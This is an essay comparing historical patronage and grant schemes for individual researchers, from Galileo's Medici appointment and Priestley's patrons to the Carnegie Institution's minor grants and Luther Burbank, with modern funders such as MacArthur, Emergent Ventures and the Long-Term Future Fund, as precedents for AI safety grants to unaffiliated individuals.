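# Philanthropic grants to unaffiliated individuals: the precedents for AI safety funding

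## Paying a person instead of an institution: what is being compared

Most money for research reaches researchers through an employer. A government agency or a foundation awards a grant to a university, and the university pays the salary, keeps the accounts and is responsible for the work. Some funders pay the person directly. Private patrons did so long before research agencies existed, and some foundations and small funds do so now. Some recipients already have a post somewhere. Others are *unaffiliated individuals*, meaning that a funder pays them directly for their own work and no university, company or charity employs them to do it.

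Funders in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, have made hundreds of such grants. The money typically covers a few months' salary, a small research budget or initial funding for a new project. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019), which pooled donations for work on risks to humanity's long-run future, gave Connor Flexman $20,000 for independent research with a collaborator. It also gave Orpheus Lummis an "upskilling" grant, as the field calls it, of $10,000 to study current AI techniques before a doctorate. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) commonly offered newcomers without a track record about 70% of what it thought they would earn in industry. The fund closed in 2026. EA Funds, which ran it, now runs a successor that pays between $10,000 and $150,000 in most cases, according to its page *Transformative AI Fund*. Larger funders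 also make some grants to individuals. For example, Coefficient Giving's *Capacity-building grants for AI risk* are open to individuals as well as organisations.

These funders look for precedents because they expect to spend far more and know little about what their past grants achieved. When EA Funds announced the new fund, it cited Nan Ransohoff's estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending. The figure deserves some caution, because EA Funds was asking for donations in the same announcement and people may not give what they intend to. In 2023 a reader asked the Long-Term Future Fund what fraction of its upskilling grantees were doing useful work several years on. A fund manager replied that it had no public data, only some light internal checks that looked encouraging. Experience also does not pass easily from one team to the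 next. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing head wrote that the Long-Term Future Fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and gave this as the main reason for retiring its name. Older schemes have at least run long enough for their grantees to succeed or fail.

### Terms, and an example in numbers

A *no-strings grant* is money that comes with no required project, report or repayment. A *project grant* pays for a described piece of work with a budget. Evaluators can compare the outcome of a project grant with its plan, but they can judge a no-strings grant only by the person's later career. In *regranting*, a donor gives budgets to several trusted people, who each make grants on their own judgement.

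The *counterfactual* is what the grantee would have done without the grant. The *treatment effect* is the part of grantees' success that the grant caused. The *selection effect* is the part that comes from picking people who would have done well anyway.

Suppose a fund receives 100 applications, gives $40,000 to each of the 20 it ranks highest and rejects the other 80. Three years later, 12 of the 20 grantees (60%) have full-time jobs in the field, as do 16 of the 80 rejected applicants (20%). Suppose also that 10 of the grantees would have found such jobs without the money. The grants then caused two of the 12 jobs, a treatment effect of 10 percentage points. The other 30 points of the gap come from selection, so the fund would overstate its effect if it advertised all 40. It spent $800,000, which is about $67,000 for each grantee with a job but $400,000 for each job the grants caused. A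 donor might still think $400,000 well spent.

Nobody can tell which 10 would have managed anyway, so evaluators need a comparison group. A good one is the *near misses*, the candidates whom the funder almost chose. If five of the ten lowest-ranked grantees in the example found jobs, and four of the ten applicants ranked just below them did, the difference is again 10 points. The comparison depends on the two groups having been similar before the decision. It measures the effect only for people near the cutoff, and the fund's top choices may have gained more, or nothing. It also requires a ranked list, which many funders do not keep or will not share.

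Asking the grantees is cheaper. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), written by the organisers of that Covid-19 research scheme, reports that 64% of the recipients who answered their survey thought the work would not have happened without the grant. Such answers are somewhat informative, because scientists know which other funders have turned them down. But recipients have a reason to flatter a funder who may pay again, and they cannot know what other funding would have arrived a month later.

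A grant may also help because others know the grantee was chosen, a gain called the *certification effect*. Boston 25 News' *The MacArthur Foundation's 'genius' fellows* (2026) notes that the recognition often brings fellows new opportunities on top of the award. The effect is probably weaker for a small AI safety grant, and some grantees do not want it. In their report on the Long-Term Future Fund's payments from January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues counted 52 grantees who had asked for no public report.

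Many of these funders also practise *hits-based giving*, which means accepting that most grants return little because a few large successes make up for the rest. This makes it hard to judge a funder from a short record. If one grant in 200 produces a great success, a fund that makes 50 grants has a 78% chance of seeing none at all, while a fund that makes 820 has less than a 2% chance. Whether a fund has had one great success or none after 50 grants is therefore only weak evidence of how good its judgement is.

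### Six schemes side by side

The oldest organised scheme in this comparison began with Andrew Carnegie's 1902 trust deed, reprinted in the Carnegie Institution of Washington's *Year Book No. 1* (1903). Carnegie gave $10 million in steel bonds and asked his trustees to discover the exceptional man "inside or outside of schools". The trustees began with "minor grants" to academic scientists across the country, according to Carnegie Science, as the institution is now called. The MacArthur Fellowship, the best-known modern case, dates from 1981. The MacArthur Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* define it as a five-year gift to people of exceptional creativity in any field. The investor Peter Thiel's foundation started a fellowship for young entrepreneurs in 2011 and still runs it (Thiel Foundation, 2026).

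The economist Tyler Cowen has led Emergent Ventures since 2018 (George Mason University, *Cowen named inaugural TIME100 Philanthropy list*, 2025). It operates from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at the university. Applicants send a short plan with a rough budget (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Tyler Cowen's Free-Market Think Tank Takes Innovative Approach to Tech Grants*), and Cowen said in a questionnaire for economists that he makes the decision himself. He still posts the winners on his blog, Marginal Revolution, most recently in *Emergent Ventures winners, 59th cohort* (2026). Fast Grants grew out of Emergent Ventures in the spring of 2020. George Mason University's *Fast Grants to aid in the development of a pan-coronavirus vaccine* (2021) gives its award sizes, and Research Money's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered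 results* gives the number of recipients.

| Scheme | Years | Size of award | Number of awards | Who decides | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Institution minor grants | From 1902; cut back after 1905 | A few thousand dollars | 75 active at the 1905 peak, 32 by 1909 | Executive committee of trustees, with expert advisers | Carnegie Science; Carnegie Institution of Washington |
| MacArthur Fellowship | 1981 to now | $800,000 over five years | 1,175, plus 20 in 2026 | Committee of about 12, then the foundation's board | MacArthur Foundation; Boston 25 News |
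| Thiel Fellowship | 2011 to now | $250,000 over two years ($100,000 for the 2024 class) | Over 300, plus 12 in 2026 | Thiel Foundation | Thiel Foundation |
| Emergent Ventures | 2018 to now | Varies; applicants propose a budget | 59 cohorts by September 2026 | Tyler Cowen | Cowen; Marginal Revolution |
| Fast Grants | From 2020 | $10,000 to $500,000 | Over 260 lead researchers | Programme run by Cowen, Patrick Collison and Patrick Hsu | George Mason University; Research Money |
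| Long-Term Future Fund | 2017 to 2026 | About $42,000 on average (total divided by grants) | Over 820 | Fund managers, mostly part-time, from the field | EA Funds; EA Funds |

### Where the match is imperfect

Few of these schemes paid mainly unaffiliated people. Most Fast Grants recipients worked in university laboratories; the examples on Marginal Revolution come from places such as Yale, Berkeley, Caltech and Stanford. These recipients already had equipment, colleagues and a salary, but lacked quick money for a new problem. Fast Grants is therefore good evidence about speed but poor evidence about whether a person can do research without an institution.

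MacArthur fellows may or may not belong to an institution. In the 2026 list published by Boston 25 News, at least 11 of the 20 fellows hold university posts, while others are self-employed choreographers, poets or visual artists. Although its founder talked of looking outside the schools, the Carnegie Institution gave its minor grants to academic scientists. Thiel fellows are outside universities almost by design, but they are mostly company founders, and 11 of the 12 chosen in 2026 are listed with a named venture. A founder who does well soon has investors and customers, and the market puts a price on the result. An independent researcher writing about AI risk has no such check, and may need grants for as long as the work lasts.

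Emergent Ventures comes closest in form, since Cowen describes it as funding individuals whose projects "can be anything", but its 59th cohort includes academics at Berkeley, Harvard and the London School of Economics as well as three grantees aged 15 or 16. Similarly, the 2019 Long-Term Future Fund round that funded Flexman's independent research also paid $50,000 for Lucius Caviola's postdoctoral work at Harvard.

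The grants differ as much in size as in who receives them. A MacArthur fellow receives $160,000 a year for five years, and a current Thiel fellow receives $125,000 a year for two. The average Long-Term Future Fund grant would have covered a few months of a software engineer's pay. Fast Grants spent about $50 million in 2020, according to Reason. That is roughly $190,000 for each lead researcher, but the money often funded a laboratory rather than anyone's living expenses. The Carnegie sums are in 1905 dollars and mean little without a comparison to salaries at the time.

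Funders also differ in selectivity, which affects how much of their grantees' success is due to selection. The MacArthur Foundation receives about 2,000 nominations a year and usually names between 20 and 30 fellows, or roughly one nominee in 80. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37.4% of its applications in the period that Bergal and colleagues cover. A committee that picks one established person in 80 will have impressive alumni even if its money changes nothing. Selection helps a fund much less when it accepts more than a third of applicants, many of them early in their careers, so its alumni will look worse than MacArthur's whatever effect its grants have.

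The six rows are also not independent experiments. The Thiel Foundation gave Emergent Ventures its first $1 million, according to the launch notice in Mercatus Center's *Emergent Ventures*. Fast Grants then started as part of Emergent Ventures, under the same director, according to Marginal Revolution's *Fast Grants update* (2020). If all three look successful, some of that agreement may come from shared networks and a shared idea of talent.

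### Four questions for every scheme

The first point of comparison is how each scheme finds people. The MacArthur Foundation accepts no applications and relies on confidential nominators. The Carnegie Institution drew 1,042 applications in 33 fields soon after its founding, according to Carnegie Science. Emergent Ventures is open to anyone, but Cowen deliberately does not advertise it, and past winners send him many of his candidates. Nomination misses people whom no expert has met, and people who have never heard of an open scheme don't apply to it.

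Funders of individuals also differ in how quickly they decide. A MacArthur nomination takes at least nine months, and normally more than a year, to become an award. The Long-Term Future Fund's median response time was 29 days. Reason reports that Fast Grants was designed to make decisions in two days, while George Mason University gives 14 days as typical. Speed matters most to people without an employer. EA Funds argues that applicants who wait too long take a safer job or start a doctorate instead. This seems plausible, but EA Funds doesn't say how many do.

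Grantees' obligations range from none to full-time work. MacArthur fellows file no reports, and the foundation does not ask how they spend the money. Thiel fellows must commit to their projects full-time. The Carnegie Institution ended its scheme of grants to individuals partly because its second president, Robert Woodward, found scattered small grants inefficient and their recipients hard to hold to account.

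The practices differ most in how they judge results. The Thiel Foundation cites the combined value of the companies and projects its fellows have founded, which it puts at hundreds of billions of dollars. Fast Grants surveyed its own recipients. The MacArthur Foundation reviewed its programme in 2024 and concluded that the selection process still finds creative people, which is a finding about selection rather than the effect of the grants. None of these assessments compares recipients with similar people who did not get the money.

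## Private patrons and scientists, 1600–1900

Before the first of those six schemes began in 1902, a person who wanted to study nature usually needed family money, a job that left some spare time, or a patron. A "natural philosopher", the older name for a scientist, needed private wealth, according to Moore (2022) in *Danger money*. The Royal Society, the British scientific academy founded in 1660, seldom paid for research in its first century and a half, though it might lend an instrument or recommend someone to the Admiralty. In its early years, its members, called Fellows, each paid sixpence on top of their fees towards experiments at the meetings.

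Patrons supported scholars directly, in return for service, company or public credit. *From Keeping 'Nature's Secrets' to the Institutionalization of 'Open Science'* (David, 2001) describes how European rulers kept natural philosophers at court alongside poets, architects and instrument-makers. Scholars reached patrons through introductions, gifts and dedications. The arrangement could end suddenly if the patron died, fell from power or lost interest.

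### Galileo and the Medici court

Galileo Galilei taught mathematics at Padua, in the Venetian Republic, when he built his first telescopes in 1609. According to the study guide SparkNotes, the Venetian Senate honoured him for them, but he kept negotiating for a post in Florence, where his former pupil Cosimo de' Medici had become Grand Duke. On 30 January 1610 he wrote from Venice to Belisario Vinta, the Grand Duke's secretary of state, in a letter translated into Spanish as *Carta enviada por Galileo el 30 de enero de 1610 desde Venecia*. He thanked Vinta for using his influence on behalf of a servant, and said he had come to Venice to have some observations printed.

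The observations appeared in March as *Sidereus Nuncius* ("The Starry Messenger"), which announced four moons of Jupiter. Galileo dedicated the book to Cosimo and named the moons the Medicean Stars. David notes that he also urged Cosimo to give telescopes to other rulers so that they could see the moons named after the Medici. In June Cosimo appointed Galileo court philosopher and mathematician and gave him the senior mathematical title at the University of Pisa. The post came with a sizeable salary and no obligation to teach.

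In modern terms this was closer to a no-strings grant than to a project grant, although everyone understood that Galileo should bring the court credit. He kept up the supply. In July he informed Vinta that Saturn consisted of three bodies, with a sketch that the Florentine science museum IMSS reproduces in *Galileo Galilei, Letter to Belisario Vinta*. (He had seen the rings without recognising them.)

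Cosimo also heard from critics of his new philosopher. Galileo complained to the astronomer Johannes Kepler that the leading philosopher at Pisa had argued in front of the Grand Duke that the new planets did not exist (Famous Trials, *August 19, 1610*).

The Medici post did not protect Galileo permanently. Cosimo died in 1621, and in 1633 the Inquisition condemned Galileo for defending the motion of the earth. A year later, in a letter excerpted in Famous Trials' *July 24, 1634*, Galileo blamed his troubles on having lost the favour of the Jesuits. He quoted a Jesuit mathematician in Rome as saying that he could have written whatever he pleased if he had kept their goodwill. Galileo heard the remark second-hand from a friend and had good reason to look for enemies, so it is weak evidence about the cause of the trial. The letter is better evidence that Galileo, as a court scholar, thought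 he needed powerful friends as much as good arguments.

### Priestley, Shelburne and the subscribers

Joseph Priestley (1733–1804) was a chemist and a minister of the Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England. *Priestley Memoirs* (1904), an edition of his autobiography, describes his income in unusual detail. At Warrington Academy, where he taught until 1767, he earned £100 a year with a house, which he called a bare subsistence. On visits to London he met Benjamin Franklin and others who studied electricity. He offered to write a history of the subject if they could supply the books, and he sent Franklin a printed copy within a year. While writing, he tested disputed points by experiment, and his letters about the results circulated among the whole group. Franklin, the physician William Watson, John Canton and Richard Price then recommended him to the Royal Society.

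Priestley moved to a congregation in Leeds, which paid him 100 guineas (£105) and provided a house. He lived next to a brewery and began experimenting with the gas from its vats, now called carbon dioxide. His equipment included an earthenware trough of the kind used for washing linen. The Royal Society gave him its gold medal for the paper on gases that followed.

Priestley had less luck raising money. He published a history of optics by subscription, but it sold too poorly for him to continue the series. He agreed to sail on Captain Cook's second voyage, but the offer fell through. He understood that clergymen on the Board of Longitude, which controlled the appointment, had objected to his religious views.

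The Earl of Shelburne, a politician and later prime minister, approached Priestley in 1772, first through Price and then in person. Priestley described the terms to a clergyman friend in a letter published by Queen Mary University of London, *To Theophilus Lindsey, June or July 1772*. He would be Shelburne's librarian, supervise the education of Shelburne's sons and collect information on matters before Parliament. He would have a settlement for life and could go on preaching. Shelburne did not expect to take up much of his time. Priestley later wrote that in practice he arranged and catalogued the books, indexed Shelburne's papers and otherwise lived with him as a friend. Shelburne added £40 a year for experiments and liked Priestley to perform them for guests, especially foreigners.

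| Years | Main source of income | Yearly sum | Work expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 1767 | Warrington Academy | £100 and a house | Teaching, five hours a day |
| 1767–1773 | Congregation in Leeds | £105 and a house | Preaching and pastoral work |
| 1773–1780 | Lord Shelburne | £250 and a house, plus £40 for experiments | Librarian and companion |
| From 1780 | Shelburne's annuity and friends' subscriptions, alongside a ministry in Birmingham | £150 from Shelburne; Priestley gives no total for the rest | Sunday services; Priestley mentions no duties to the subscribers |

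After about five years Shelburne became cooler towards Priestley. Shelburne's friends had tried to stop Priestley from publishing his view that human beings are wholly material. Shelburne himself never did, and when Priestley asked whether he had any fault to find, Shelburne said he had none. Under terms the two men had signed at the start, Priestley was entitled to £150 a year for life when they parted in 1780, and he recorded that Shelburne paid it punctually. He wrote that the separation cost him half his income, and by his figures the total from Shelburne fell from £290 to £150 a year.

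By then some friends had started to pay for his research. John Fothergill, a physician, had noticed that Priestley left many experiments unfinished because of the expense, and proposed a subscription of £100 a year. Priestley declined because Shelburne might notice the spending and take offence, but he accepted £40 from Fothergill and three others.

After Priestley's break with Shelburne, Fothergill's circle gave him more, enough to also cover some of his living costs so that he would not have to take pupils. Priestley named 14 regular subscribers, including the potter Josiah Wedgwood and the Birmingham manufacturer Samuel Galton. Wedgwood also supplied retorts and tubes, and pressed him to take a larger allowance than he wanted. A Mrs Rayner, whom Priestley called his chief benefactress, gave him 100 guineas for the move to Birmingham and 400 guineas soon after. Her two gifts came to £525,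 more than two years of Shelburne's salary. Priestley turned down hints of a government pension under two prime ministers because he wanted to stay independent of the court.

Joseph Priestley arrived at Shelburne's house with enough material for one volume on gases. He published that volume, wrote three more before he left, and had material for another. During these years he isolated the gas now called oxygen. In his first seven or eight years in Birmingham he published two more volumes, along with papers for the Royal Society and a great deal of theology.

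Priestley's patrons probably did little to make him a chemist, but they probably increased how much chemistry he did by a good deal. Schofield, in *The Enlightened Joseph Priestley*, treats Shelburne's offer as recognition of a status that Priestley had already earned, and Priestley had indeed won his reputation and his medal on a minister's pay, working with a washing trough. The history site Revolutionary Players instead lists leisure, patrons and money as the keys to his success. Fothergill had seen experiments stop for lack of money even when Priestley was at his best paid, and Priestley himself thought that without help in Birmingham he could have worked only on a very small scale. His testimony is open to doubt, as any grantee's is, because he wrote his memoirs partly to thank the people who were still supporting him.

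### Why a patron would trust other scholars

Neither Cosimo nor Shelburne could easily check the work he was paying for. In his theory of the origins of open science, David uses this difficulty to explain why scholars started to publish their findings, even though medieval students of nature, alchemists and craftsmen had good reasons to keep theirs secret.

David starts with what patrons wanted. Some wanted useful things, such as better guns or drained land, and a useful discovery may be worth more if rivals do not know it. Others wanted what he calls ornament, the prestige of having a famous scholar at court. A ruler gains no prestige from a secret, so these patrons had a reason to let their scholars publish.

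In the sixteenth century, mathematics made natural philosophy harder for outsiders to judge. A duke could judge a portrait himself but not a proof, and he risked embarrassment if he sponsored a fraud or a heretic. Patrons therefore left much of the judging to other scholars. Scholars who wanted support needed evidence that their peers respected them, so they corresponded widely, set each other public problems, competed for prizes and sought election to learned societies, all of which involved revealing what they knew.

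The last part of the argument is that one patron seldom paid enough, or reliably enough, for a scholar to depend on him alone. Each patron knew that the scholar might use the money to please someone else, so none had much reason to pay a lot for exclusive service. This gave scholars another reason to become widely known.

David also draws on the economist Lars Stole's work on agents who serve several employers at once. Suppose a discovery brings 100 crowns' worth of prestige to whichever of two dukes receives the dedication, and the scholar would accept 30 crowns. A single duke could pay little more than 30, but two would bid against each other and push the price towards 100. If the discovery is instead a pump that would drain both dukes' land, each gains when the other pays, so each is tempted to wait. The example leaves out the hidden information that matters in the formal models, but it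 shows why rivalry over prestige favoured the scholar. David traces the rivalry to feudalism, which had divided Europe among many rulers. He contrasts Europe with imperial China, which in his view had the talent but a single political authority, and did not institutionalise open science.

The theory rests on economic reasoning and the order of events, and David makes no systematic comparison of courts or scholars. He also reports that Europeans founded about 2,500 learned societies between 1500 and 1800, at least 700 of them in the sixteenth century, and that most served interests broader than science. Many scholars were therefore meeting and exchanging work in organised groups before mathematics became a problem for patrons, which limits how much the theory can explain. David claims only that patronage explains the norms of open science "at least in part", and the evidence does not support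 a stronger claim.

Galileo's case fits the account of motives closely, since moons named after the Medici were useless unless other courts heard of them. It also supports the point about rivalry, because he was already honoured in Venice when he bargained with Florence. It gives weaker support to the claim about disclosure. According to *Replication or Monopoly*, a study of the 1610 observations, Galileo worried less that astronomers would reject his findings than that they would confirm them too easily, then make their own discoveries and deprive him of credit. He therefore kept powerful telescopes, and the knowledge of how to build them, from other practitioners, though he wanted princes to have telescopes. Rewarding scholars for being first gives them a reason to announce results, but also to withhold whatever would help others make the next discovery.

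It is also unclear whether Cosimo relied on the opinion of other scholars. He had been Galileo's pupil and could judge him at first hand, and a senior philosopher at Cosimo's own university was still disputing the discovery of Jupiter's moons two months after Galileo's appointment.

Priestley's case supports the claim about reputation more strongly. Price, who recommended him to Shelburne, was also one of the four men who had recommended him to the Royal Society. Shelburne could find Priestley through such recommendations because Priestley had already met Franklin's circle. An equally able minister who had never visited London would probably have remained unknown to Shelburne.

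Priestley's case gives less support to David's claim about having several patrons. While Shelburne employed him, Priestley was nervous about having a second source of money, and he accepted less than half of what Fothergill offered. Having many supporters did make him more secure after 1780, but these subscribers pooled their money for research they all wanted done rather than competing for prestige. Some asked him not to name them, and several knew enough science to judge the research themselves. This does not refute David's model, which concerns the courts of an earlier period, but it suggests that friendship and shared interest can produce terms as generous as competition does.

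### Darwin, and the scientists nobody remembers

Charles Darwin (1809–1882) was the grandson of two members of Priestley's circle in Birmingham and the Midlands, Wedgwood and the physician Erasmus Darwin. He never held a paid scientific post. He sailed on HMS *Beagle* without a salary and then lived on family money. He had worked out the main idea of natural selection by the end of the 1830s but did not publish it until 1858, and he spent eight of the intervening years studying barnacles. A patron who wanted prestige or a committee that expected results might have lost patience with him.

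Darwin is the best-known example of what an able person can do with time, money and no supervisor, and the example often appeals to people who want to fund independent researchers. But it is little evidence of how well independence works in general, partly because Darwin had few alternatives. *Funding scientific research* (Farrier, 2025), a doctoral thesis on the Royal Society's grants, points out that there were very few ways to get money for research at the start of the nineteenth century. If nearly everyone doing research was paying for it personally, then nearly all the famous scientists would have been independent, whether or not independence helped them.

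The other difficulty is survivorship bias, because we remember the people who succeeded. Suppose that 2,000 gentlemen devoted their lives to private research and 10 became famous, while 5 of 100 salaried researchers did. A list of great scientists would then contain twice as many gentlemen, although the salaried researchers succeeded ten times as often. These numbers are invented, and we can't know the real ones because nobody kept a register of the gentlemen whose research failed.

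The two patronage cases are also subject to survivorship bias, so they don't show how often patrons chose well. Historians study these cases because Cosimo chose Galileo and Shelburne chose Priestley. David observes that the new mathematical learning gave charlatans more opportunities, but the courts that hired them have left much less of a trace in the history of science.

The later grants are better documented. According to *Funding Victorian science* (Mills 2021), the Royal Society's Council printed the names of unsuccessful applicants together with the successful ones. The University of St Andrews dataset *Funding scientific research* (2026) gives the value of each award under the society's main scheme from 1850 to 1914, with details of the recipients' ages and whether they were Fellows. A historian could use the printed names and the dataset to follow rejected applicants as well as recipients,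 though the early rounds were probably too small for firm conclusions.

### From patrons to grant committees

The Royal Society began making its own grants after the chemist William Hyde Wollaston gave it £2,000 for scientific purposes in 1828. Several others followed his example, and the resulting Donation Fund made small awards to people who applied to the Council. Moore describes one recipient, the geologist Algernon Thomas, who received £75 to collect tuatara, a New Zealand reptile, for breeding. He camped alone on a small island, lost his lantern to angry seabirds and got lost in the dark above a cliff, where he abandoned that night's catch. He later had a distinguished career and was knighted. Neither that night nor his later success is a fair measure of what the £75 achieved.

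Public money followed in 1849, when the prime minister, Lord John Russell, offered the society a sum to distribute. A committee recommended spending it mainly on publishing accumulated observations, making new ones and buying instruments. It also left room for "private individual scientific investigation", because many researchers still had no scientific employer. The first round, in 1850, had £1,000 to award, worth roughly £122,000 in 2021 by Mills's estimate. It attracted 11 applications, all from Fellows. In 1853 James Joule and William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, shared £100, the yearly sum Fothergill had once offered Priestley, to continue their experiments on how gases change temperature as they expand.

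The scheme became known as the Government Grant, and it raised questions that private patrons had never faced. Moore describes it as voted by Parliament from 1849, but according to the Royal Society's *Letter from Lord John Russell, Downing Street, to the Earl Rosse*, the 1851 payment came from a "Special Services" fund. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that in 1855 Russell had to defend such payments in the House of Commons against the charge that the fund was meant for charity.

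By 1876 the grant had grown to £4,000 a year, and the society had begun to worry that the press might accuse the Fellows of favouring their friends, since many awards went to Fellows in London. It also worried that government departments might start proposing the research. The biologist T. H. Huxley, who had received a grant, called the grant "the gravest and most troublesome business" the society had undertaken. The society responded with separate boards for each subject and a growing set of rules.

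The grant committee still relied on other scholars' judgement, which David thinks is the most important part of patronage, but now the judges and many of the applicants belonged to the same society. Mrs Rayner could give Priestley 400 guineas because she admired him, whereas a committee spending public money needed reasons it could defend and paperwork to prove them. But the committee could also fund people outside any one patron's acquaintance. Farrier finds that the recipients included a significant number of non-Fellows and many women.

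At first these grants covered research expenses, so they were most useful to people who already had an income. By the start of the twentieth century, Farrier reports, researchers could also apply for "personal" grants towards their living costs, and several philanthropic funds operated alongside the government's. More researchers also had salaries by then. In the mid-nineteenth century German universities had started to employ scientists to do research, and in David's account competition between institutions then created an academic job market. When the Carnegie Institution made its first minor grants, after 1902, British scientists had been applying to committees for small sums for half a century.

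## The Carnegie Institution and the search for the exceptional person, 1902–1940

The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie first planned to found a national university in Washington. He told his trustees in January 1902 that he had dropped the plan because a new university might weaken existing ones. Instead, he endowed a research foundation, the Carnegie Institution of Washington, with bonds that paid $500,000 a year. Under his trust deed, it was to help each "exceptional man" it found to make the work that suited him "his life work". Taken literally, this meant supporting people throughout their careers, which went beyond the Royal Society's grants for research expenses.

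Carnegie also let the trustees change the conditions for spending the money by a two-thirds vote, and told them that no clause in the deed was more important. He said he had asked the British politician Arthur Balfour whether he knew of any body of men wise enough to legislate for the next generation, and that Balfour did not. The clause let the trustees search less for exceptional people and build more laboratories, and within a few years they did.

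### Small grants to working scientists

An executive committee of seven trustees appointed 18 groups of advisers, in fields from anthropology to zoology, to review applications and propose ideas. The committee also wrote to nearly a thousand prominent scientists for suggestions. The advisers were mostly professors, museum curators and heads of government bureaus, and they had over a thousand applications to consider.

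The committee believed that nobody working alone could deal thoroughly with the largest problems, so it favoured big organised projects in the long run and made small grants while it planned them. It also expected small grants to uncover talent. Promising people would do research under supervision, the weaker ones would drop out, and the Institution would give the best equipment to whoever remained. This is a cheap way to find exceptional people if early work predicts later work and the right people get in at the start.

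The Institution made its first three grants, totaling $6,000, in the spring of 1902. The marine laboratory at Woods Hole received $4,000, the psychologist James McKeen Cattell $1,000 to draw up a list of the scientists of the United States, and Hideyo Noguchi and Simon Flexner $1,000 to continue their studies of snake venom. After the trustees voted $200,000 for research that November, the committee divided most of it by field, with $21,000 for astronomy and $1,600 for psychology. Another $25,000 was for research assistants, whom the Institution would appoint for a year at a time.

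These were project grants. Recipients had to report on their methods and results and acknowledge the Institution's help in print, and any equipment they bought belonged to the Institution. The money went largely on assistants, books, instruments and materials, so it was of little use to someone without an income. The committee also refused to support students early in their studies. With these rules, and with advisers drawn from universities and government, the Institution was unlikely to meet many exceptional people outside the schools. The minor grants are therefore much better evidence about small sums for working scientists than about Carnegie's original idea.

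### Woodward's case for departments

Robert Woodward, a mathematician and dean at Columbia University who had chaired the physics advisers, became president in 1904. He complained that the recipients of small grants were hard to hold to account. The difficulty was more likely that a professor with a Carnegie grant still worked for a university than that money went missing, because grantees filed reports and returned what they had not spent. The engineer W. F. Durand, for example, returned $381.53 in 1907. Carnegie Science stresses that Woodward wanted researchers who answered to the Institution, and quotes the historian Nathan Reingold's judgement that it was to be "a real participant in research" and not just a "disbursing agency".

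Woodward gave more reasons in the Carnegie Institution of Washington's Year Book for 1907. Departments left the Institution with buildings and instruments, while minor grants mostly left it with no assets, though he conceded that other researchers could reuse some of the apparatus. The departments and other projects already under way also needed the whole annual income. He defended the large share that went to physical science, including biology, by saying that experts and contemporary society approved of it, and he thought it wise to pursue research that met with approval rather than opposition. That policy is reasonable for a laboratory but poor for finding exceptional people, because some of them do work that their contemporaries reject.

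By 1907 the balance had shifted a long way, as a selection from that year's allotments shows.

| Recipient | Allotted in 1907 |
|---|---|
| Geophysical Laboratory | $108,500 |
| Nutrition Laboratory | $102,086 |
| Solar Observatory | $92,500 |
| All 28 minor grants together | $64,139 |
| All research associates and assistants | $16,400 |
| Luther Burbank, plant breeder | $10,000 |

Five of the 28 minor grants went to institutions or publications. The other 23 averaged less than $1,900. For 1908 the trustees voted $379,940 for departments and large projects and $50,000 for minor grants, research associates and assistants combined.

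Woodward's own report also contains the best evidence for the small grants. He called publications the most important measure of a research institution's productivity, and 21 of the 38 volumes the Institution issued in 1907 came from minor grants, which received about a tenth of that year's research money. He accepted that small grants to competent investigators would be as productive as the departments.

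The comparison is skewed in favor of the small grants, however. The volumes came from several years of work, including years when small grants received a larger share of the money. By then the departments had also spent about two-fifths of their money on land, buildings and equipment, and some had hardly begun their research. The Solar Observatory was still preparing a 100-inch telescope, which Edwin Hubble used in the 1920s to show that there are galaxies beyond our own. No number of $1,900 grants to separate astronomers would have built it. Merriam, a later president, made the same argument more generally in *The Carnegie Institution of Washington*, writing that the most important problems had become so complicated that only groups could study them effectively.

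Woodward continued to fund individuals, but moved the money towards long-term research associateships for proven investigators such as the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who later won a Nobel Prize. This kept Carnegie's promise of lasting support but gave up the search for exceptional people, since others had already found these investigators. Carnegie did not object. He gave another $2 million in 1907 and $10 million in 1911, and told the trustees he was delighted with their progress.

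### Luther Burbank

The Institution backed one exceptional man from outside academia, the plant breeder Luther Burbank. He had only an elementary education, according to the National Inventors Hall of Fame's *Luther Burbank*. He bred the Burbank potato, sold the rights for $150, and used the money to move to Santa Rosa, California, where he ran a nursery and as many as 3,000 plant-breeding experiments at a time.

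The Institution paid Luther Burbank $10,000 a year, more than five times its average minor grant to an individual. Its accounts show three yearly payments by October 1907, totaling $30,000. The encyclopedia entry *Burbank, Luther* describes a five-year grant, which would bring the total to about $50,000.

In return for its grant to Burbank, the Institution wanted scientific knowledge. Comstock House History's *Burbank's Follies* (2008), a local historian's account that quotes the correspondence, shows that officials insisted on records that trained scientists could organize and publish. A separate grant paid for a researcher to learn Burbank's methods. The first researcher left after a few months, and Carnegie then suggested that a scientist "who perhaps has done nothing" should go to Burbank "cap in hand".

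In 1906 the Institution sent George Harrison Shull, a young botanist on its staff, to record Burbank's methods. Burbank answered direct questions but did most of his work in his head, so there was little for Shull to copy. *Burbank Follies Part III* (Comstock House History, 2010) recounts that by February 1907 an editor from a Minneapolis publisher was living in Burbank's old house and going through his scrapbooks for a ten-volume work on the same methods. Burbank assured Shull that the two projects did not conflict. The same article reprints a letter from Shull's fourth stay, in which he complained that he had had two hours of Burbank's time in nine days, while his superiors were pressing him to finish.

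Woodward was much more polite in public. In the 1907 Year Book he wrote that the work was going as well as the available time allowed, and that Burbank was "necessarily and properly" busy with his own affairs. A reader of the annual report alone would not have guessed how badly the arrangement was working, which is a reason to be cautious about any funder's published account of its own grants.

Shull eventually decided that Burbank's procedure was more art than science. The Institution ended the payments after five years, although the press had reported they would last ten. By then other scientists had grown irritated by the extravagant claims people were making about Burbank's plants.

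The Institution had judged Burbank's talent correctly but set the wrong terms for his grant. He produced more than 800 strains and varieties over a career of 55 years. He ran no controlled experiments and kept fragmentary notes, but he repeatedly crossed very diverse plants and selected hard among the offspring, which is still the basic method of plant breeding. His income depended on new varieties and he was negotiating a book about his methods, so he had little reason to spend his days explaining them to a botanist. The Institution could have paid him to breed plants and judged him by the plants, but it tried to buy a scientific account from a man who did not work scientifically.

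Nobody can say what the $50,000 changed, partly because the records are poor. Burbank was already famous and had a business of his own, so he would probably have bred most of the same plants without the money. The clearest gain was a side effect. William Cannon, another staff botanist, used Burbank's hybrids in his own studies of plant tissue.

### The Guggenheim Fellowships

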